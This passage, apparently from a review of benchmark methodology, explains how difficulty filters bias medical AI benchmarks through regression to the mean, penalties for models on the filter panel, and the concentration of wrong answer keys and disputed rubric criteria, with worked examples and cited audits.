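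Checking whether this happened in the real study would require the models' results on the discarded cases, broken down by criterion weight. If the models also missed critical criteria far more often than trivial ones there, the finding would hold for the whole pool. The filter would explain much of the contrast if they met critical criteria at least as often as trivial ones. Ismail and colleagues report no results for discarded cases and don't say how many cases the clinicians wrote. If the clinicians wrote only these five and all of them passed, the filter removed nothing and the objection does not apply.

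The contrast has weaknesses that don't depend on the filter. The models met 27 to 45% of the moderately important criteria (weight 3) and 24 to 38% of the critical ones (weight 4), so they did about as well on both. Only the ten weight-1 criteria and the single weight-2 criterion stand out. Some of these probably concern the form of the answer, since every model met all five style criteria and seven of the eight about following instructions. Saying that the models handle form better than clinical content may therefore be more accurate than saying that they miss what matters most.

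One case also dominates the counts. No model met 55 of the 108 critical criteria (51%), and 33 of these belong to case 5. In the other four cases, no model met 22 of 70 (31%). Without case 5, Claude would have met between 57 and 64% of the critical criteria instead of 42%. (The range is there because at least one model met five critical criteria in case 5, and the published counts don't show how many of the five were Claude's.)

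The clinical examples are still worrying, because a filter can make failures look more common than they are but can't create them. In case 2, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against the diagnosis made on admission, but all three models kept that diagnosis. In case 5, they treated asthma as ruling out labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, whereas the rubric required them to weigh the drug's benefits against the risk to the patient's breathing.

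*ClinConsensus* gives some independent evidence of the gap between form and content. The eleven models it evaluated met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance, but only 38.8% of the criteria on a case's clinical content, and every model showed the gap. *ClinConsensus* weights all criteria equally, so weighting couldn't have made its filter favour cases where models failed the important criteria, although the filter also removed cases that models did well on.

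### Regression to the mean

A model can score low because a case is hard or because it gave a worse answer than it usually would. A builder who selects low-scoring cases will therefore include some that the model usually answers better. When the models answer the selected cases again, the average score usually rises, even though the models haven't improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

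Take 100 hard cases, on which a model scores 0.40 on average, and 100 easier ones, on which it averages 0.70. Suppose that each answer lands 0.15 above or below the average for its case, with equal chance. The hard cases then score 0.55 or 0.25, and the easier ones 0.85 or 0.55. A cut-off of 0.60 keeps all the hard cases and, on average, the 50 easier ones on which the model was unlucky. The retained cases scored 0.45 when the builder selected them, but they will average 0.50 when the model answers again. The effect shrinks if the builder averages several answers before applying the cut-off:

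| Answers averaged per case | Hard cases kept | Easier cases kept | Mean when selected | Mean when answered again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 100 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

More generally, let μ be the average score in the pool, V the variance of the cases' true averages, and E the variance due to luck in a single answer. If the true averages and the luck are both roughly bell-shaped, a case that scored x should on average score μ + ρ(x − μ) the next time, where ρ = V/(V + E). When luck accounts for half of the variance, ρ is 0.5, and a case that scored 0.30 in a pool averaging 0.60 should score about 0.45 next time. Averaging four answers per case divides E by four, which raises ρ to 0.8, so a case that averaged 0.30 should score about 0.36 next time.

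Ismail and colleagues report the same scores they used for selection, so those scores are probably somewhat lower than fresh answers would earn. Averaging over three models reduces the effect of chance. Case 5 is very unlikely to have been selected by chance, since all three models scored 0.12 or less. But case 2, with a mean of 0.57, might well have missed the cut-off with fresh answers, and any other cases the clinicians wrote might have met it.

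Clean measurements of this effect on medical rubrics are hard to find. The closest comes from programming tasks, where Li used random panels of eight models to select the hard tasks. Being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.05 points when Li scored the same answers used to select the tasks, but by only 1.24 points when he scored the model's answers to those tasks in another prompt format. Most of the drop was therefore specific to the answers used in the selection. This split is approximate because, as Li points out, changing the prompt format isn't the same as repeating the run.

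Regression to the mean may also have affected the scores in *ClinConsensus*. The filter removed cases that physicians scored above 50%, yet when physicians later graded answers from eleven other models to 250 cases, they counted 51.0 to 54.3% of the criteria as met. The higher scores could also be because most of those models were newer, or because different physicians did the grading.

Bad luck in the selection seems to have had little effect on HealthBench Hard. Flathers and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 conversations and got 0.157, compared with the published 0.16. The new score should have been clearly higher if bad luck had shaped the subset and the published score came from the same answers used to select it. It is uncertain whether the score came from those answers, so results from newer models are more informative. OpenAI published the subset in 2025, before Claude Opus 5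 and GPT-5.6 Sol existed. These two models scored 0.620 and 0.610 on the full set of 610 mental-health conversations, but 0.415 and 0.408 on the 119 of them that belong to HealthBench Hard. If those 119 had been selected by luck, the two models would have scored about the same on both sets.

The subset is harder, but for mental health it doesn't separate models more reliably. Kimi K2.6 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.17 on the full set and by 0.25 on the subset. However, the subset has only a fifth as many conversations, so the margin of error for each model roughly doubles, from about 0.02 to 0.04.

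### A pass mark from physicians' own answers

The cut-offs of 0.60 and 50% are not based on clinical practice, but *ClinConsensus* has a second threshold that is. It had physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answer a random sample of 285 cases, and other physicians grade the answers on the usual 30 criteria per case. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (34%), or 10.2 per case, which *ClinConsensus* rounded to a pass mark of 10.

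An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores 0%. From 10 upwards, an answer that meets s criteria scores (s − 9)/21, so ten criteria give 4.8%, fifteen give 28.6% and thirty give 100%. The threshold is meant to stop models from getting credit for scattered correct remarks in answers that miss most of the case. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of all criteria, the most of any model, but scored 32.9% with the threshold applied. Grok 4.1 Fast, in last place, fell from 39.6% to 17.8%.

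A pass mark is applied to each answer and leaves every case in the benchmark, whereas a retention threshold removes cases on which models score too high. If a new model met 25 criteria on every case, its score under the pass mark would be 76%, which readers could compare with earlier models' scores on the same cases. If the builders used that model alone to filter at 50%, no cases would remain. The pass mark also stays at 10 when models improve, because it comes from physicians' answers. None of the eleven models reached it on 160 of the 2,500 cases, and readers can see this from the scores without anyone selecting those cases.

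The physicians met a median of nine criteria, so at least half of their answers would earn nothing under a pass mark based on their own average. Even Grok 4.1 Fast met a larger share of the criteria, although the models' grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than physicians were in the comparison above. This may be because physicians write shorter answers than a list of 30 criteria rewards. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, physicians' answers on HealthBench Professional score 0.437, also below GPT-5.4's 0.481. A score below 0.60 may therefore be normal for a competent clinician. Ismail and colleagues don't report scores from clinicians who hadn't written the cases, so their cut-off has no human reference point.

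The pass mark may partly depend on the filter. If the 285 cases came from the retained set, physicians answered only cases on which three models had scored 50% or less, and their average might have been higher on the discarded cases. But the exact pass mark matters little for comparing models, since the same five stay at the top with pass marks from 6 to 16.

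## How a filter penalises the models that took part in it

A difficulty filter lowers almost every model's score, but it usually lowers the scores of models on the filter panel more than those of equally good models outside it. This extra loss is the own-vote penalty. It occurs because the panel's mistakes helped determine which items stayed, so the retained set contains more items that those models got wrong than a neutral selection would. The penalty matters most when a results table includes models from both inside and outside the panel, because readers will mistake the resulting gap for a difference in ability.

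### Six items and a four-model panel

Suppose models A, B, C and D screen six items, and the builder keeps an item if fewer than two of the four models answer it correctly. Model U is not on the panel, but it answers four of the six items correctly, the same number as A.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
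| C | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| D | ✓ | | | | | |
| U (not voting) | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

With A on the panel, the filter keeps items 4, 5 and 6. A answers one of them correctly and scores 33%, while U answers two and scores 67%. If U replaces A, the filter keeps items 3, 5 and 6 instead and the scores are reversed, so the model on the panel gets the lower score in both cases.

Items 3 and 4 account for the whole difference. Only one of B, C and D answers each of them correctly, so A's vote decides whether the item stays. A gets item 3 right, which removes it, and gets item 4 wrong, which keeps it. A's vote changes nothing on the other four items, because either at least two of B, C and D answer correctly or none of them do. A's vote can therefore only remove items that A gets right or keep items that A gets wrong, and neither can raise A's score.

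### The general rule

Li proves that this holds for any panel, any pool of items and any threshold on the number of correct votes. Take a panel model m and an outside model u. Let H be the retained set when m votes, and H′ the retained set when u votes in its place. Call e the number of items that stay only if m votes, and l the number that stay only if u votes. Model m got all of the e items wrong and all of the l items right. If s(H) and s(H′) are m's scores on the two sets, and |H| is the number of items in H, then

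s(H′) − s(H) = [e · s(H′) + l · (1 − s(H′))] / |H|

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, and m never scores higher on H than on H′. In the example, e and l are both 1, s(H′) is 2/3 and |H| is 3, so the penalty is 1/3.

The proof assumes that the same answers are used in the filter's vote and in the score. If m answers the items again, it may get some of the e items right and some of the l items wrong, so the difference could be positive or negative.

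The example also assumes that the filter removes items only for being too easy. *MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark on finding errors in clinical texts, filtered its samples with eight models in eleven configurations, as some models were run both with and without a thinking mode. It kept a sample only if between one and seven configurations handled it correctly. A model's correct answer can therefore remove a sample, as in the example, if seven other configurations also handled it correctly. But it can also save a sample that every other configuration missed, which raises that model's score. Whether a panel model gains or loses overall depends on how many samples fall into each case.

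When a filter uses rubric scores, a model's relatively low score on a case can raise its overall mean by keeping that case in the benchmark. In the five-case study by Ismail and colleagues, the digoxin case stayed under the 0.60 cut-off because GPT 5.4 scored only 0.46 on it. A model that scored 0.56 or more in GPT's place would have pushed the case out. But 0.46 is higher than GPT's average of 0.365 on the other four cases, so keeping the case raised its overall mean to 0.384. A low score still makes a case more likely to stay, so panel models should usually lose from a rubric filter, but Li's proof doesn't guarantee it.

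### The size of the penalty

Li measured the penalty using only archived results from two tests. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had results for more than a hundred models, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had results for 75. For each panel size, he drew 100 random panels of models and applied the rules of BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro, the filtered versions of the two tests.

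He then replaced one panel model with an outsider and scored the replaced model on the new retained set. For comparison, he kept that model on the panel, replaced a different member with the same outsider, and scored the model on the resulting set. Both panels include the outsider, so the difference between the two scores mainly reflects whether the model itself took part in the filtering.

On BigCodeBench, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points on a panel of eight models and by 0.39 points on a panel of 96. On MMLU, it lowered the score by 6.48 points on a panel of eight and by 1.03 points on a panel of 64. The BigCodeBench penalty was close to 35 points divided by the number of models on the panel. This makes sense because each vote decides fewer items on a larger panel. The MMLU penalty shrank more slowly. With four models, the penalty was between 8 and 10 points on both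 tests. Most medical panels are also small, with ten models or fewer.

Some of the penalty remains when a panel model gives new answers. BigCodeBench states each task in two formats, a detailed description inside the code and a shorter instruction in plain language. Li filtered tasks using panel models' answers in one format, then scored the same models in the other. The penalty was 31 to 34% as large as on the answers used for filtering, for panels of 4 to 64 models and whichever format was used to filter. Models on neither panel scored almost the same on both retained sets, so the sets differed little in general difficulty. The remaining penalty therefore probably comes from tasks that are hard for the model in either wording. Retesting a panel model on the finished benchmark would probably remove most, but not all, of its penalty.

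### Related models

Models from the same line, meaning they share a developer's base model or series, tend to make similar mistakes, so one model's vote can lower the score of another that never voted. Li tested this for seven lines by comparing two kinds of eight-model panel. In the first, one line held four seats. In the second, it held one, and the other three went to models of similar ability from other lines. The line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the questions kept by the first panel, relative to similar models from lines that had the same number of seats in both panels.

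The effect was clear for six of the seven lines, at 0.33 to just under 1 point. Li had decided in advance to call anything below one point small. But enlarging the panel does not reliably remove the effect. When Li also counted the votes of a model's relatives, those votes added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to the penalty on MMLU, and this added penalty did not shrink in larger panels as the penalty for the model's own vote did.

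In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a stronger version of this with older language models. They used AFLite, which filters a dataset against a single model. It trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. They applied it to four language-understanding datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

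When the tested model and the filter shared a pretrained base, the tested model typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. The tested and filtering copies had gone through separate training, so the drop came from weaknesses they shared, not from reusing the same answers.

Models unrelated to the filter also ranked differently from one filter to another. In one dataset, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about 33%. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model. With 18 models in such a narrow range, a few answers can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues thought this might explain much of the reshuffling, and they advised researchers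 not to measure a filtered dataset's difficulty with the models used to filter it.

### What happened with MMLU-Pro

Random panels show how large the penalty can be, but benchmark builders don't choose their panels at random. The penalty can also be checked on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that people use. Its builders filtered MMLU with eight models, four of them from Meta's Llama 2 line, and then reviewed the questions by hand. Li found 6,580 of the 14,042 original questions in the finished benchmark. He had access to archived MMLU results for five of the eight filter models, and compared each with models outside the panel that had similar overall accuracy.

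On the retained questions, the five filter models scored an average of 1.68 points lower than expected from their overall accuracy. Li repeated the calculation on 53,130 groups of five outside models, and none showed a gap that large. The gap varied widely among the filter models. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points below expectation and Llama-2-7b 2.02 below, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were each about one point below and Yi-6B was 1.06 above. Without Llama-2-13b, the average shortfall would be about 0.8 points.

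The result is weaker on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten answer options. The filter models did 1.57 points worse there, but about one in seven comparison groups of outside models showed a gap at least as large.

Filtering changed the order of the models considerably. Of the 2,775 pairs among the five filter models and 70 outside models not descended from any of the eight, 261 swapped places between the full set and the retained questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. Most of the excess came from weak models, whose order meant little because they scored close to chance. The 31 outside models that scored below 40% on the full set scored 24.2 to 27.3% on the retained questions, where guessing would get 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, which is within the range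 for random selections.

None of the 261 swaps was large enough to count as an established reversal, in which one model is reliably ahead on the full set and the other is reliably ahead on the retained questions. Li therefore found no proof that the filter had ranked any of the models used in it below an unrelated model that was actually weaker. Established reversals appeared only when he added 79 models that other developers had built from the filter models. In all 36 of these reversals, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

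Difficulty doesn't fully explain this. Li also drew random selections that matched the retained questions on subject, estimated difficulty and answer key. Descendants of Llama-2-7b swapped places with unrelated models in 34 to 44 of 770 pairs on those selections, compared with 315 on the retained questions. The later review by hand may have contributed, but the published files don't show which step removed each question.

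Other filtered benchmarks have kept their rankings. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks, and Li found no more swaps there than random selections produce. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, removed only the questions that all seven panel models answered correctly, which left 1,696 of 2,665. The paper checked the effect on rankings more directly, by repeating the selection with six models at a time and testing the seventh on the result. The left-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set.

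An eighth model, which wasn't on the panel, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the retained questions. A panel model with the same full-set score would have scored 56.0% on the retained questions, a penalty of three points. It must have answered all 969 discarded questions correctly, so fewer of its correct answers would be among the retained ones. The panel models' scores on the retained questions ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%, so a three-point penalty would rarely change the order, though it could when two models have close scores.

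### Medical benchmarks

All of Li's evidence comes from programming and general-knowledge tests. Nobody seems to have repeated his experiment on a medical benchmark, although any builder who kept the panel's votes could. For now, readers can only check which models voted and look for signs of a penalty in the published scores.

Zuo and colleagues scored 18 models on MedXpertQA, including both voters and non-voters from its difficulty filter. For one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exact version scored had also voted. It came ninth on the text questions with 21.3%, behind Llama 3.3 70B at 24.5% and DeepSeek-V3 at 24.2%. Twelve of the 18 models scored between 15 and 22%, so small effects can change the ranking. Three more points would have put Claude in sixth place.

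The size of Claude's penalty is hard to estimate. One correct answer from Claude seems to have been enough to remove a question, which is a harsher rule than those in Li's experiments. But the published score comes from new answers to the reworded questions. Claude also helped reword them, and the effect of this is unknown. A ranking on unfiltered exams would help estimate the penalty, but the paper's comparison with such exams covers only four models, and Claude isn't one of them.

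Two versions of GPT-4o provide a more suggestive comparison. The August 2024 version voted, and Shao and colleagues later measured it at about 23% on the text questions. The November 2024 version, which had not voted, scored 30.4%. A seven-point gap between versions three months apart looks like an own-vote penalty. However, the scores come from different teams, the newer version may simply be better, and it had also helped reword the questions.

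Li recommends that builders report panel models and their relatives separately from other models, and state whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the vote. On MedXpertQA, only four of the 18 models, two from Google and two from DeepSeek, would count as unrelated to the panel, if all models from one developer or built on its base models are treated as relatives. Six of the 18 belong to the Qwen line, which supplied one of the small voting models for text and one for images. Qwen has an even larger share of the votes in *MedRECT*, with eight of the eleven configurations. That is a higher concentration than in the half-panels Li tested, so Qwen models that didn't vote may also be penalised somewhat there.

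*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this penalty in medicine. It is a set of 585 patient questions that contain a false assumption, for example that advanced lymphoma can't be treated. The researchers built the set in three runs, one each against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each run the targeted model wrote questions and then answered them, and a question qualified if the model missed the false assumption. Physicians reviewed the questions before seven models answered the whole set.

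GPT-4o fully corrected the false assumption in 5.8% of the questions. No run had targeted GPT-4 Turbo, an older model from the same developer, and it did so in 15.4%. A penalty for being targeted would produce this pattern. GPT-4o was also the most exposed model, since the run against it produced 868 of the 1,692 questions that qualified before balancing and review.

But Gemini and Claude were also targets, and they did best, at 27.2% and 19.8%. Selection can't easily explain all of GPT-4o's low score. If the final set kept the original proportions and GPT-4o failed every question from its own run, it would still have corrected only about 12% of the others. The design also can't separate the effect of being the target from the effect of writing the questions, and the questions Gemini wrote were the hardest for every model. Zhu and colleagues therefore provide weak evidence of a penalty and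 no estimate of its size.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, tested for the opposite bias, in favour of the model families used in filtering, because its filter kept questions that several models had handled well. Fifteen models from those families did not score significantly higher than three from other families (p = 0.30), but a comparison with only three models could easily miss a real difference.

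Ismail and colleagues scored only the three models on their panel, so no outside model has an advantage in their results. The three models' answers also counted equally in selecting the cases. But the same answers were used for both selection and scoring, and Li found the largest penalties in that situation. If someone tested a fourth model on the same five cases, part of any lead it had over the other three could come from not having been on the panel. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a finance benchmark, avoids this problem by using only the other 16 models' answers to decide which questions count as hard for each of its 17 models.

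## Wrong answer keys and disputed criteria among the items that remain

A difficulty filter counts an item as hard whenever a model's answer differs from the key. Sometimes the key is wrong, and the filter keeps an item that the model answered correctly. Wrong keys are uncommon in most exam banks, but the filter discards mostly items with correct keys, so wrong keys make up a larger share of what is left.

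### How much a filter concentrates errors

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 questions in a pool (3%) have the wrong answer marked as correct. This rate is realistic, since Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier audits that found an average of at least 3.3% of labels wrong across ten machine-learning test sets, and errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. The single model used for filtering answers 95% of the 970 sound questions correctly, so it misses 48.5 of them on average. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer as the key only 5% of the time, so an average of 28.5 are marked as misses. The retained set has 77 questions, and 37% of them have a wrong key.

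Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let w be the share of wrong keys in the pool, a the share of sound items that the model answers correctly, and b the share of wrong keys that it matches. The share of wrong keys in the retained set is

w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

In other words, the filter multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by (1 − b)/(1 − a). In the example this factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which takes the odds from 3:97 to 57:97. Other inputs give very different results:

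| Wrong keys in the pool | Sound items answered correctly | Wrong keys matched | Wrong keys in the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 5% | 37% |
| 3% | 99% | 5% | 75% |
| 3% | 80% | 5% | 13% |
| 3% | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 3% | 95% | 50% | 24% |
| 3% | 95% | 95% | 3% |

The effect is small when few keys are wrong to begin with, or when the model is weak and misses so many sound questions that wrong keys account for only a small share of its misses. It disappears if the model matches wrong keys as often as right ones, which could happen if it had memorised them. The effect is largest when a strong model filters a pool that is easy for it, which is the situation that usually prompts filtering.

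A builder who doesn't know a or b can still calculate an upper limit on the share of wrong keys after filtering. If a filter keeps a quarter of the pool, that share can rise at most fourfold, even if every wrong key survives. MediQAl's filter kept 26% of its single-answer questions, so a 3% error rate before filtering could have risen to 12% at most. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's pool, discarding only the questions that all twelve models solve would keep 53%, so a 3% error rate could rise to 6% at most. Discarding every question that any of them solves would keep 3.5%, and the limit would then be too high to be useful, since wrong keys could make up most of the retained set.

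Wrong keys also make the room for improvement look larger than it is. On the 77 questions in the example, a physician who answered every sound question correctly and never matched a wrong key would score 63%.

### The 107 questions that every model missed

Such a strict rule leaves the 107 questions that all twelve models missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the one in the key. Of the 107 questions, 48 come from MedMCQA and 42 from PubMedQA.

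Some of the remaining items are clearly defective. One MedMCQA question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and others have garbled answer options. For other items, the correct answer depends on interpretation. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index alone, a scale of everyday functioning, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". In several more PubMedQA questions, the answer depends on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

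Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the twelve, audit the answer keys of 612 questions. These were the 107, the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 picked at random from those that every model solved. Claude received the questions in mixed order, without the models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked every objection. An objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

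| Questions | Audited | Wrong | Outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed | All doubtful keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 | 65 (61%) |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 | 60 (13%) |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivation predicts this pattern. The 125 doubtful keys are 4% of the 3,076 questions, though the true share is probably somewhat higher because most of the pool went unaudited. Among the questions that a strict filter would keep, 61% have doubtful keys. Only 17% of the 107 have outright wrong keys, so most of the doubtful keys belong to questions with more than one defensible answer.

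No clinician has adjudicated these questions, and the auditor is a language model that may share mistakes with the other twelve. In 45 of the 94 questions with a shared answer, the auditor gave that answer too, which could mean that the key is wrong or that all the models learned the same error. The auditor accepted the key in 35 of the 94, although at least eight models had agreed on a different answer, which suggests that shared errors are common. Agreement among models is therefore a reason to check a key, but it can't show that the key is wrong.

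Removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two DeepSeek models that had been tied. Only the 60 doubtful questions on which the leading models disagreed could have changed the ranking, and they were a small part of a large pool. They would affect the results more in a benchmark limited to questions on which strong models disagree, where about one answer key in eight would be doubtful.

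### When clinicians answer the questions that GPT-4 missed

Evidence from people is scarcer. The best comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets for studying how well people and models find errors in long solutions. One dataset, Adversarial MedQA, has 319 licensing-exam questions with five options each. According to the key, a version of GPT-4 had missed 255 of them and answered the other 64 correctly, a mix Recchia and colleagues chose so that the model would score 20%, the same as guessing.

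Two clinicians answered each question. The first was always the same medical resident, and the second came from a pool of nine, most of them doctors in the UK. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. They saw GPT-4's full answer and had to critique it, but they did not see the key. Neither clinician gave the key's answer on 97 questions (30%). Each clinician agreed with the key on only 51 to 59% of their questions.

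Both clinicians disagreed with the answer key on 97 questions, about 26 more than expected if they had made their mistakes independently. Wrong keys could explain the surplus, but so could harder questions, which both clinicians would be more likely to miss. Recchia and colleagues marked the 97 as unreliable because both clinicians may have been wrong, the key may have been wrong, or UK practice may differ from the American practice that the exam assumes.

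The clinicians may also have found GPT-4's answer persuasive. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model did poorly on this set. The first clinician then agreed with the model on 58% of questions, down from 69%, and with the key on 58%, up from 46%. The share of questions on which neither clinician gave the key's answer fell from 37% to 25%. Results for the second group of clinicians hardly changed.

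The clinicians didn't also answer a set of ordinary exam questions under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much of the 30% is due to selection. Their results still give a human reference point. A model that scored 55% on these questions would match doctors who had half an hour and the internet, even though 55% would look like a failing grade on a licensing exam.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

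*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on many subjects, including biology and medicine. Its builders discarded every exact-answer question that a model got right. This is close to the worst case in the derivation, because strong models had to fail each question and a wrong key guarantees that they do.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found that about 29% of the text-only biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. It attributed the problem to the incentives used to build the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller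 vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and found 18%, or 25% under a stricter count of expert disagreement.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, in which outside experts judged every question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check. The team accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, more than 92% were well posed, but 38.2% had an invalid answer. One of these answers placed the damage that causes a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of eye movement, in the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the oculomotor nerve begins.

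The 38.2% applies only to questions that failed the first check. If biology and medicine questions failed that check at the same rate as the whole benchmark (73%), about 28% of all of them would have invalid answers, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

Seven models scored between 8 and 20% on the original versions of the questions whose text or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, and between 43 and 52% on the corrected versions. Each model did better on these corrected questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. So the questions weren't unusually hard, and many probably passed the original filter only because of their faults.

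Some of the gain may be circular, since models proposed some of the corrections, although experts made the final decisions. The filter's contribution to the error rate is also uncertain, because very hard questions are difficult to key correctly with or without filtering, and none of these audits covered the questions that the builders discarded.

### Criteria that physicians dispute

Physicians may disagree about whether a response meets a rubric criterion, although a rubric has no single answer key that can be wrong. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether one response to a conversation met one criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

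Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the particular combination of response and criterion, or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a benchmark builder can't fix the problem by replacing a few graders.

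Disputed criteria lower scores for a simple reason. When two physicians disagree, one marks the criterion as met and the other doesn't, so on average it earns half its points. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met overall, which means that the rate must have been about 85% where they agreed. Take rubrics with ten equally weighted criteria and responses of the same typical quality:

| Disputed criteria out of ten | Expected score | Kept by a cut-off of 0.60? |
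|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | no |
| 5 | 0.68 | no |
| 8 | 0.57 | yes |

The third case stays in the benchmark because physicians disagree about how to mark it. Its clear criteria are no harder than those of the other two cases.

The HealthBench judgements show some of this pattern. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of combinations in the group with the lowest pass rates (under 50%), but on only 1.9% where nearly everything passed. Part of the difference arises because a pass rate near 100% leaves little room for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found a weaker but clear relationship when they left each judgement out of its own pass rate. They also found that physicians agree about clearly bad responses, so a filter that keeps only disastrous failures may leave fewer disputes than one that keeps everything below a moderate cut-off. They didn't analyse HealthBench Hard separately, so the share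 of disputed criteria in that subset is unknown.

Disagreement seems to depend more on missing information than on medical uncertainty. In a subset of conversations that physicians had labelled for uncertainty, the rate of disagreement was 28.0% when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical (for example, when the evidence was unsettled), and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain even if every conversation were complete.

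Adding the missing facts to the conversations would also make some of them worse tests. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on the conversations about seeking context, where a good response may need to ask for those facts. If a builder supplied them, physicians might agree more often, but the conversation would no longer test whether the model asks.

Using a model as the grader doesn't settle the disputes either. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians between 55 and 75% of the time, about as often as physicians agree with each other. It gives a verdict on every response, so on a disputed criterion it matches some physicians and contradicts others. In a set with many such criteria, a model can gain points by matching the grader's tendencies.

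### Expert review after filtering

The obvious remedy is to have physicians review the questions the filter keeps. This is efficient because the filter concentrates the errors. In the example at the start, reviewers could find 28.5 of the 30 wrong keys by checking 77 questions instead of 1,000. But they would have to be very thorough. If they removed 80% of the questions with wrong keys, 10.5% of the remaining questions would still have one, over three times the rate in the original pool. Getting back to the original 3% would require catching about 95%, or 18 out of every 19.

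The physician review of MedXpertQA, for example, fell short of this. The physicians deleted 223 questions, 4.8% of those they received. Zuo and colleagues list 968 errors that the review found, grouped by type. The largest group, 399, consists of answer options that didn't fit the question, and another 290 are inconsistencies in the information given. The errors were counted in questions that two language models had rewritten, so the review mainly fixed errors introduced by the rewriting. None of the listed types is a wrong answer key.

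The guidelines instructed reviewers to check the original question for factual errors first and mark faulty questions as invalid, so some of the 223 deletions may have removed wrong keys. But the guidelines didn't instruct reviewers to answer each question themselves before seeing the key. A physician who already knows the official answer can usually find a reason for it, especially on a difficult question outside their specialty.

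The 223 deletions are also few compared with the number of errors that may have reached the reviewers. If 1% of MedXpertQA's 37,543 candidate questions had wrong keys and nearly all of those survived the filters, the reviewers would have received about 375 of them. That many could well have survived, because the filter on human results would tend to keep them too. When most people choose the right answer and the key is wrong, the question looks very hard for people. Even if every deletion had removed a wrong key, about 150 would have remained, or 3.4% of the published benchmark.

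Some of the remaining questions also have visible faults. One that Zuo and colleagues print as an example asks which drug in a patient's current regimen is causing his symptoms, but four of the ten options are drugs he doesn't take.

MedicalAgentsBench's reviewers removed only five questions for wrong answer keys, or 0.6% of those they checked. That rate is hard to believe for questions that most models on the panel had missed. The benchmark's PubMedQA questions are the most doubtful, since every model scored below chance on them.

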